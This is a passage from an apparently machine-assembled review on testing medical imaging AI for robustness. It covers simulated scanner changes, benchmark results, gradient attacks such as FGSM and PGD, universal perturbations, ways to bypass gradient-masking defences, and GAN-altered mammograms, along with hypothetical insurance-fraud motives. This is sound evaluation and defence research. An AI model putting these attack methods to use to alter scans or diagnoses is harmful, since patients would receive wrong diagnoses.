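| CT | Lower dose, thicker slices, another kernel | Noise or blur on the finished image | Noise in the raw measurements, then a new reconstruction |
| MRI | Movement, uneven brightness, another field strength | Blur, ghost copies, a brightness gradient | Movement added to the raw signal, or repeat scans of volunteers |
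| Pathology slides | Paler or darker stain, poor focus, air bubbles | Colour shift, blur, drawn-on bubbles | A second scan of the same slide, or a newly stained neighbouring section |
| ECG | Loose electrodes, muscle activity, mains hum | Random noise | Noise recorded from real electrodes, added to clean traces |
| Patient records | Tests that nobody ordered, a failed data feed | Random deletion of values | Deletion in patterns that hospitals show |

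The effect of field strength in MRI is hard to imitate with a filter, because a stronger magnet changes the contrast between tissues as well as strengthening the signal. According to *磁共振成像系统人工智能软件功能审评要点*, Chinese review points for AI in MRI systems, the pixel values have no fixed physical meaning, and the same body part can look quite different with another scanner model, field strength or operator. The document also covers what the software does if some images in a multi-part scan are missing.

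For an ECG, testers usually grade noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power). At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the heart's signal. Random noise is a poor simulation of a loose electrode, which makes the trace jump or drift in ways that can resemble a real abnormality. Swapped electrodes produce a clean trace with the wrong pattern, and the best response from a model is to report the swap.

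A missing value in a patient record often carries information. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a patient without one is usually less sick. A tester who deletes lactate values at random creates records of very sick patients with no lactate result, which are uncommon in practice. It is more realistic to remove every result from one laboratory for a day, as a computer failure would.

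### Image filters and simulated physics

A CT scanner counts X-ray photons, and a count of N varies by about √N. Cutting the dose to a tenth therefore raises the relative noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Reconstruction smears each noisy measurement along a line through the image, so real noise forms grains and streaks, especially across the shoulders. Noise that a tester adds separately to each pixel of a finished image lacks this pattern.

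Yadav and colleagues added noise to the raw measurements of 100 screening scans to simulate 25% and 10% of the original dose, then reconstructed each version with three kernels. Hospitals seldom keep raw measurements, which limits this method. One public collection contains finished images of 100 patients, made in a similar way, at 10% of the usual dose for the chest and 25% for the abdomen. *RIQE* (2026), which uses that collection, calls them "simulated reduced-dose images" because nobody rescanned the patients at the lower doses.

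Image noise on modern scanners does not always follow the square-root rule. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology to ultra-low-dose*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) scanned a plastic chest and cut the tube current to a sixteenth, which by that rule should raise the noise fourfold. Noise rose 3.4 to 4.5 times with filtered back projection, the classic reconstruction method, but only about 1.4 times with a method that uses a neural network to remove noise. A simulation based on filtered back projection would therefore make the images from the neural-network method too noisy, and would leave out any errors the network introduces.

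Slice thickness is easier to simulate, because averaging neighbouring thin slices closely approximates a thick one. For example, a solid 4 mm nodule might have a CT value of 100 units and the surrounding lung −900. A 5 mm slice that contains the whole nodule averages 4 mm of nodule and 1 mm of lung through the nodule's centre, which gives −100. If the nodule is split equally between two slices, each averages 2 mm of nodule and 3 mm of lung, which gives −500. The nodule then looks more like a hazy ground-glass nodule, and the software may miss it or assign the wrong type.

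Soliman found that simulated dose reduction hardly affected a nodule detector, but 5 mm slices did. The test was small and may have included scans used to train the detector. Soliman's explanation is that random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so the expected brightness stays the same. That is true on average, but a detector works on one noisy image at a time. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) tested a detector with the same design and training data, and reports that noise made detection fragile. The results may differ because the two tests used different amounts of noise.

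The kernel can lower performance more than either. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program on real reconstructions of scans from 300 people in a Chinese screening programme. The program had to decide whether each scan contained an uncalcified nodule with a solid part, above a minimum size. Its sensitivity was 77.5% with a medium-soft kernel and 31.5% with a sharp kernel applied to the same scans.

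The program marked the most important nodule about as often with the medium-soft kernel (87.4% of cases) as with the sharp one (82.0%), but with the sharp kernel it usually got the type wrong. Among the nodules that the researchers could compare, it agreed with the radiologists on the type of 50 of 57 with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In one example it labelled a solid nodule as calcified, and calcified nodules did not count. A test that measured only detection would have missed most of the problem. Increasing the slice thickness from 1 mm to 2 mm made little difference, with a sensitivity of 74.8%.

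### When the change destroys the finding

Noise can hide a nodule completely, and then "no nodule" is a fair description of the image, though wrong about the patient. A tester who counts every changed answer as an error blames the software for missing information that the image no longer contains.

Phantoms help separate nodules hidden by noise from visible nodules that the software misses, because the tester knows exactly what is inside them. Tsuchiya and colleagues put solid and ground-glass nodules of 3 to 12 mm at four places in a plastic chest phantom and scanned it three times at each setting, which gave 96 chances per setting to find a nodule. At the lowest dose, with filtered back projection, the commercial software found none, while two radiologists could see 60 of the 96. The radiologists knew where the nodules were, so this is a generous estimate of what was still visible, which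 is what the tester needs here. The software missed all 60 visible nodules, and its other 36 misses are not evidence against it.

The researchers traced part of the failure to an earlier step, in which the program identifies the lung. The noise was too strong for it to do this, and it ignores nodules outside the area it identifies. With the neural-network reconstruction at the same dose, the software found 63 nodules and the radiologists found 84.

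A fair score for altered patient scans likewise counts only the abnormalities that radiologists can still see. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 nodules on clean scans and 60 on noisy ones, a drop of 30 percentage points, but radiologists can see only 70 of the nodules on the noisy scans. If the software found 67 of those 70 on the clean scans and finds 60 of them on the noisy ones, its sensitivity for visible nodules fell from 96% to 86%, a loss of 10 points. For the other 30 nodules, the best output would be a warning that the scan is too poor to read.

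Phantoms also let testers vary one setting at a time, though studies disagree about which settings matter. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Influence of CT Imaging Conditions on the CT Image*, scanned 15 artificial nodules under 14 sets of conditions. The kernel had the strongest effect on image texture, while tube voltage and dose had no significant effect. They advise makers to include a variety of kernels in test sets. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of CT Scan Parameters on the Measurement of CT Radiomic*, found instead that 18 of 20 measured features of solid nodules changed with dose and 19 with the reconstruction method. Li's team examined five texture features and corrected for multiple comparisons, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies measured image features, which can change without altering the software's answer.

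A phantom can also exist only in a computer. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (2023) describes simulated mammograms of digital breasts, with four lesion densities, three lesion sizes, four breast densities and five doses. The tester knows the true answer for every image and exposes nobody to radiation. But artificial nodules and breasts are simpler than real ones. The spheres in Tsuchiya's chest phantom had no spikes or scars around them, and scanning the same 32 nodules three times still tests only 32 different nodules.

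### The bone-age model

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray to see whether growth is early or late. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes a test of the model that won a 2017 contest for this task. The researchers, led by Samantha Santomartino, called it a computational stress test, although they used simple changes to ordinary X-rays rather than unusual real cases. They took 1,425 X-rays from the contest's data and 1,202 from another collection, then rotated, flipped, brightened and inverted them, changed the contrast and resolution, or added the letter that marks left or right.

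The model generalised well, with no significant difference in average error between the two collections of unaltered images. When the researchers turned the hands upside down, the average error rose from 6.9 to 45.2 months, and the average estimated age fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months. A radiologist would turn the image round. According to *stress testing deep learning models building resilient radiology models*, a report on the study's published version, 15 of the 21 alterations changed the average error significantly. In the outside collection, even mirroring the image or adding an "L" raised the error.

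In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) also counted errors that would change the diagnosis, because a tiny change can be statistically significant with more than a thousand images. A child's development is considered delayed or advanced if the bone age is more than two standard deviations from the child's real age. Upside-down images produced 30% more of these diagnosis-changing errors. The researchers could count them only in the outside collection because the contest data did not include real ages.

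A representative of the model's maker asked how often such changes occur in clinics. Santomartino replied that some were extreme, but that rotated or overly bright images were not unusual and milder changes also caused errors. The researchers checked only a sample of the altered images, so some of the harsher changes may have removed detail that a radiologist would need, though rotation removes none. Errors caused by rotation are also easy to fix, since a program can check the hand's orientation first. Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024), in *Iterations on a Classic*, set out to train a new model that would handle such variations better.

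### Benchmarks across many models

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applied changes at five severities to 12 medical image collections, chosen to suit each type of image. For example, pathology slides received stain deposits and air bubbles, and skin images received the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. The table gives balanced accuracy for five networks and their error relative to AlexNet, an old network, multiplied by 100.

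| Network | Clean images | Altered images | Points lost | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60 |

Accuracy on clean images did not predict how much accuracy a model lost on altered ones. DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16 differed by less than a point on clean images but by nearly 13 points on altered ones. How models compare also depends on the measure. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet but has a worse relative error, because relative error averages many ratios, and a ratio becomes very large when the alteration barely affects AlexNet.

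Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on the changes used in the test. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the same kinds of changes they later tested, its AUC on altered images rose by 9.2 points on average. When they left the tested category out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 points from an ordinary method of varying training images. More than half of the improvement therefore came from training on the tested category. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the changes in their test.

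Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested models that learn from images paired with text. They criticise MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images and for using different changes for each image type, and apply the same seven changes to five image types. Their own model, adapted with a few clean images, made 24% as many errors as the baseline on clean blood-cell images. With impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, that figure rose to 99%, so the model lost almost all of its advantage. On retinal photographs, it was slightly better than the baseline when the images were clean but made 2.5 times as many errors under impulse noise.

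Cui and colleagues take the opposite view on changes tailored to one type of medical image. Nine of the 15 changes that did most damage to models that outline organs or lesions were of this kind, such as light reflections in endoscopy. They also tested general and medical AI models on questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on altered ones. MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points. Google has since released several newer generations of Gemini, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

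The effect of altering the images depended heavily on the task. After extra training to locate findings, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on altered ones, but image captions hardly changed for any model. The caption score counts words shared with a reference text, so a model that writes much the same caption for every chest X-ray would look very stable.

### From simulated changes to another scanner

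A new scanner changes many things at once. In the collection behind *RIQE*, both manufacturers' chest scans have thinner slices and a sharper kernel than their abdominal scans, so those scans alone cannot separate the effect of the kernel from that of slice thickness or anatomy. Simulation can separate these effects. But software that withstands a sharp kernel and a low dose separately may still fail when a hospital uses both, so a test should include the combinations that real scanners use.

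Scan settings recorded in the image file don't fully describe those combinations. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* includes a phantom whose images came from two reconstruction methods but carried identical kernel labels. A maker who simulated only the labelled differences would miss this difference. The same study used pairs of real soft and sharp reconstructions from an American screening trial, as well as simulated changes. Such pairs are a good check on a simulation. If a simulated sharp kernel lowers sensitivity by 5 points and a real one lowers it by 40, the maker should not rely on the simulation.

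Good agreement on such pairs is evidence only for the settings the pairs cover, not for another manufacturer's noise-removal network or the different patients at the hospital that bought the scanner. Simulation is most useful for finding the settings at which software starts to fail, so that the maker knows which real scans to collect.

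## Worst-case perturbations found by attack algorithms

Random noise rarely produces the damaging combination of pixel changes that an attack algorithm searches for. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested both kinds of change on UNI2-h, a network that sorted images of bowel tissue into nine types with 97.4% accuracy. Random noise of up to 20 grey levels out of 255 per pixel hardly affected the network. A pattern computed to disrupt it, within the same limit, cut its accuracy to 12.3%, about the same as guessing.

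### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose nodule software gives each image the score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight that the software learned in training. It flags the image if the score is above 0. Let there be 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This is about 2.5 grey levels, too little for a radiologist to notice. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 push the same way, so the score falls by 1. An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, and the software clears it.

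If the attacker changed each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel. The typical change in the score would be √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an image has n pixels, the average size of a weight is m, and no pixel changes by more than ε, the attacker can move the score by up to ε × m × n. The possible effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

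### The two standard attacks

A neural network has no single weight per pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss in place of weights. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the true one. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. During training, developers compute the gradient for the network's parameters and adjust them to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

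For a small change δ to the image x, with g₁ to gₙ as the entries of ∇L,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, each term is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The altered image is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient calculation, so it is very quick.

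The approximation is good only close to the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, even reports that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is evidence against Goodfellow's view that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. One large step can therefore miss the worst change. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

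xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. A tester might let each pixel change by up to 4 grey levels and take 20 steps of half a level each. Testers usually run the search from several random starting points within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

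### What the tester has access to

In a white-box test, the tester has the model's parameters and can calculate gradients exactly. Makers can always run such tests on their own software. Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of cases the model still gets right after the attack.

In a black-box test, the tester can only submit images and read the answers, as a hospital could with a product it has bought. Some black-box attacks try many changes to an image and keep those that lower the model's confidence. A transfer test needs even less access. The tester trains a substitute model, alters images to fool it, and submits them to the real product. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses. If the images don't fool the product, the substitute may have been too different from it. The result then shows that an attacker using that substitute would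 struggle, but the product could still have low robust accuracy.

### Retinas, chests and skin

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) used public images to build three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. They ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, in both white-box and transfer tests. They also tried a visible patch that covers part of an image and that an attacker can reuse on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches of ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

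| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Attack patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary-image patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The models misclassified every image in the white-box PGD test with an average confidence of 100%, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the errors. The transfer results probably overstate what an outside attacker could do, because the substitute models had the same network design as the attacked models.

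Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the same three tasks to find the smallest change that fools the models. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255), the PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. On a CT scan displayed with a lung window of 1,500 Hounsfield units, one grey level is about 6 units, well below the noise of a low-dose scan.

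The researchers concluded that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, for which they cite a typical perturbation limit of more than 8 grey levels. That figure comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer. The medical tests counted any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve, so the real difference is probably smaller.

They offer two explanations. Medical images are full of fine texture, so the model's answer is sensitive to pixels over a large area. Developers also often take networks designed to recognise a thousand kinds of object and use them for a yes-or-no task, and the loss of such an oversized network can rise very steeply around each image. The evidence for both is a set of maps for selected images. A direct test would compare networks of different sizes on the same scans. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks resist attacks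 better when trained to do so, so size alone is unlikely to be the cause.

Ma and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could use the network's internal features to separate altered from original images with an AUC above 0.98. The altered images were easy to detect because the attack had shifted the network's attention to areas far from the disease. But the researchers had designed the attacks to fool only the diagnostic model, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both at once. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already defeated one of the detection methods on everyday photographs.

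### Heart tracings

An attack must suit the kind of data. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that sorts ECGs from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Ordinary PGD added square-edged steps that no heart produces, and clinicians picked out 95% of those tracings when shown them next to the originals. The researchers then smoothed the change by averaging it over neighbouring moments, and clinicians identified the altered tracing 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

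The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the tracings it had read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of altered and original tracings and on average judged 246.5 pairs to show the same type of rhythm. In *ECGadv* (2019), a similar study with 12 original tracings, cardiologists gave every altered tracing the same label as its original.

Han and colleagues also made 1,000 variants of one altered tracing by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result. The network misread all of them. An attacker therefore doesn't need to produce one exact pattern, and small inaccuracies in a recording would not necessarily undo the attack.

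### Medical foundation models

Many newer products start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and developers add a small classifier for each task. A weakness in the foundation model can then affect every product built on it.

Wang and colleagues computed one fixed pattern from 900 tissue images and one pathology model, UNI2-h, in about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. When they added this pattern to new images and tested six other pathology models, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. The pattern also lowered accuracy by about 20% on images of other tumours from a separate collection. When they tailored a pattern to each image instead, accuracy fell to 0% on those images but stayed at 95.0% on others. The fixed pattern could change images by up to 20 grey levels, far more than in Ma's tests,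 and became easier to see as this limit rose.

Transfer attacks also work, though less completely, on general AI models that accept both images and text. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) used four public image-and-text models as substitutes for the target models and changed only the background of 1,000 medical images. The attack was scored from 0 to 1 by combining how similar the image still looked with another language model's rating of how far the diagnosis had changed, so the score is not an error rate. It was 0.67 on InternVL, an open model, 0.41 on the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.34 on a small medical model trained to reason. In one case, a model described a brain scan showing a possible tumour as completely normal.

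Attacks with full access to the model cause larger losses. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that the accuracy of medical image-and-text models with ordinary additional training fell to about 25–26% under PGD. Resistance to everyday image problems does not carry over to these attacks. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), every small model lost much of its performance under FGSM and PGD, including one whose design had helped it with realistic noise and blur.

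### When a good result means little

A model may withstand an attack only because the attack is weak. In Ma's skin test, the model kept 30.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.4% under PGD with the same perturbation limit, so a maker who ran only FGSM would overestimate its robustness. The choice of attack can also change how models rank. In the ZACH-ViT study, the model that ranked first overall under FGSM came second under PGD.

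FGSM is still common. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), in which AI agents audit clinical models, uses it as the main gradient-based test. Some models in that study had been trained on FGSM examples, so the test repeated the attack their developers had prepared them for.

A defence can also hide the gradient without making the model safer. Suppose nodule software first rounds every pixel to a coarse scale. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD makes no progress, and the software keeps its full accuracy. An attacker can get round this by rounding as usual when running the model but ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient. If the software instead resizes each image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes.

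Athalye and colleagues used such methods on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The researchers list five warning signs:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM does better than PGD | Many steps should find at least as much as one |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | More information should not hurt the attacker |
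| Accuracy stays above 0% with no limit on the change | An attacker could replace the image entirely |
| Random tries find errors that PGD misses | PGD is not following a useful gradient |
| A larger limit does not produce more errors | It includes every change that the smaller limit allowed |

Gradients can be unsound even when these signs are absent, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed for defences that add random noise inside the network.

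Testers can reduce the risk of overestimating robustness by running several different attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. It counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on 60 of 100 scans, another fools it on 55, and together they fool it on 75. Robust accuracy is then 25%, whereas the stronger attack alone would give 40%.

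Even a suite of attacks can miss errors. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) ran a new suite on 45 leading defences. For 29 of them, robust accuracy was lower than in any earlier evaluation.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model returns most often. If this answer comes up with probability at least p₁ and every other answer with probability at most p₂, the result cannot change for any alteration smaller than

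R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values. If all of them change by the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of 0.32/√150,528 = 0.0008 per value, or about a fifth of a grey level, while Ma's attacks used one full level. The tester could certify a larger distance by adding more noise, but a standard deviation of 0.25 is already 64 grey levels, enough to hide a faint 4 mm nodule.

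The method is also slow, because the model must process every scan many times. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a gap between the accuracy it can certify and the accuracy that other defences achieve in attack tests. Researchers have only begun to apply it to medical images. *CalCErt* (2026), for example, extends it from certifying the model's answer to certifying how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A certificate covers only the kind of change it was calculated for, so one for small pixel changes does not cover a rotated scan or a new scanner. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

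### Adversarial training and its cost

The most successful defence so far is to train the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true answer and δ for any change within the limit. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the altered images right, and repeats this throughout training. With 20 steps of PGD, each batch needs 20 extra gradient calculations.

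Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was 81.4%. Mądry's PGD-trained models were 89% accurate on digits and 46% accurate on small everyday photographs under the strongest attacks the team tried. PGD training also withstood new attacks from Athalye and colleagues, who found no hidden gradients in it. In medicine, SafeMed-R1's attack-trained models kept most of their performance under PGD, while the performance of conventionally trained models collapsed.

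The protection mainly covers the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained on changes capped at a set amount per pixel gains only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that chest X-ray models remain partly vulnerable after such training, and criticises existing tests for concentrating on pixel noise. Generative models can make changes that look more natural than pixel noise.

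Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, though it doesn't always. In Goodfellow's digit experiment, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. But several studies have found a loss of accuracy on harder tasks. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical problem for medicine, since protecting against a possible attacker would mean fewer correct diagnoses for ordinary patients.

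Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. Suppose standard software finds 95% of cancers on normal scans and none on attacked scans, and adversarial training changes these figures to 90% and 50%. If q is the share of scans that somebody has attacked, the two versions find equally many cancers when

0.95(1 − q) = 0.90(1 − q) + 0.50q,

which gives q = 9%. Below one attacked scan in eleven, the trained version misses more cancers overall. A maker who expects almost no attacks would therefore do better to look for defences that don't cost accuracy, such as checks on whether a file has changed.

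### Would anyone attack a scan?

Sceptics doubt that anyone will tamper with medical images pixel by pixel. An intruder who can alter scans on a hospital's network could delete them or edit the report without having to compute a perturbation. Medical Xpress reported in 2020 that Han's team conceded an attacker would need direct access to the ECG data. The team still wanted regulators to require testing before approval. Finlayson and colleagues quote an earlier paper on self-driving cars, which suggested that changing viewpoints might reduce adversarial examples to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

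They reply that medical images have standard positions and exposures, so an attack does not have to survive changes of angle or light. They add that the person who submits an image may gain from a wrong answer. American dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer used software to confirm that surgery was necessary, a dishonest doctor could alter images before sending them, without breaking into any computer system. Swapping in another patient's image would be riskier than altering the right patient's, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a person almost as well as fingerprints. A drug company could also alter scans in a trial where software measures tumours, and an insurer could make mild eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery.

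These cases are all hypothetical and depend on software making decisions that people now make or check. A dishonest clinic might find it simpler to photograph a mole repeatedly and submit whichever picture the software calls malignant. But the technical barriers are lower than they were in 2018. With a fixed pattern like Wang's, the attacker doesn't need the target model or advance access to the patient's image. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, 2021) describes a device that feeds the disturbance into the sensor readings.

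Hospitals can block some of these routes without changing the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash, a short code computed from the file, as soon as they take an image. If anyone later alters a pixel, a new hash of the file will not match the stored one. This would not catch a patch stuck to a camera lens or a device wired to an ECG sensor. Device makers also have cybersecurity duties in the United States and the European Union, and waiting for the first known victim before testing would be hard to justify.

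Another argument for these tests is that they show what a model has learned, even if no one attacks it. Han and colleagues note that cardiologists read an ECG by coarse features, such as the interval between beats, which small disturbances barely change. A network that fails after such a disturbance must be relying on finer detail. Han and colleagues also expect coarse features to work better on new devices. However, UNI2-h failed under Wang's pattern but was almost unaffected by random noise of the same strength, so a poor worst-case score is weak evidence that a model will fail on an ordinary noisy scan. When doctors check every result, a buyer should give more weight to tests on real scanner differences. Worst-case tests matter more when the software's answer releases a payment or controls a device before anyone checks it.

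## Test images made by generative models

A generative model can change the medical content of an image, whereas a gradient attack only adds a faint pattern. The model can add a tumour to a healthy mammogram, remove the signs of a collapsed lung from an X-ray, or generate a new scan of a disease that few hospitals have seen. Testers use such models to search for images that make software err, to produce examples of rare findings, and to change one feature of a real image while keeping the rest. What they have to check depends on the purpose. For example, a generated rare tumour has to resemble the real disease, while an edited X-ray should differ from the original only where the tester intended.

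### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image x and gives the probability D(x) that it is real. They train against each other on one objective:

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images.

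If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1) = −0.21. The generator affects only the second term, and it lowers the sum by making images to which the discriminator gives a higher probability of being real. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones, it gives every image 0.5 and the sum is −1.39. Developers alternate between training the two networks until neither improves.

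This objective rewards images that look real and contains no medical knowledge. It also does little to make the generator produce rare cases. If one training scan in 1,000 shows a carcinoid, a generator that never produces one is penalized very little, because the discriminator could use the omission to identify only 0.1% of the real scans.

A diffusion model has no opponent. During training, the developer adds random noise ε to a real image x₀ in varying amounts:

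xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε,

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the last image is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, usually with a caption such as "pneumothorax". To make a new image, the program starts from noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. This takes many passes through the network, while a GAN needs one. But it also makes editing easy, since the program can add noise to a real X-ray and then remove it under a different caption.

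### Images made to fool the software

*Black-Box Transferable Adversarial Attack Method Based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to make small perturbations. The generator takes a chest X-ray and a target disease and produces a pattern to add to the image. Training uses a discriminator to make the result look real and another loss term to reward wrong diagnoses. Once trained, the generator can perturb new images without calculating gradients for each one.

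The researchers attacked a network that recognises 15 lung conditions, without access to its parameters. They fed it artificial images, trained a substitute network to copy its answers, and designed the attack on the substitute. Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong diagnosis, succeeded 68.95% of the time. Untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong diagnosis, succeeded 79.34% of the time. The rates fell to 23.40% and 32.52% against other networks, so the attack depended heavily on copying the network under attack. That network was also wrong on about a fifth of the unaltered X-rays with nodules. If the untargeted rate includes such errors, it overstates the effect of the attack.

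In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women and trained a model to separate cancers from negative cases. They also trained two GAN generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and the other to remove it. On the test images, the model correctly classified 44 cancers and 319 negative cases. After the generators altered these images, the model changed its answer on 42 of the cancers and 209 of the negative cases, or 251 of 363 (69.1%).

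That figure is not comparable with the success rate of a pixel attack, because the model is right to find no tumour if a GAN really has removed it, as it is when noise hides a nodule. Scored against the altered labels, the model's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real mammograms, possibly because the generated cancers were more obvious than real ones. At a lower resolution, the AUC on altered images was 0.79. Checking whether anyone had changed the files could have prevented most of these errors, but better diagnostic software would not have.

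The team also asked five breast radiologists to say whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. The radiologists then studied 100 real images next to their altered versions and judged 440 new images.

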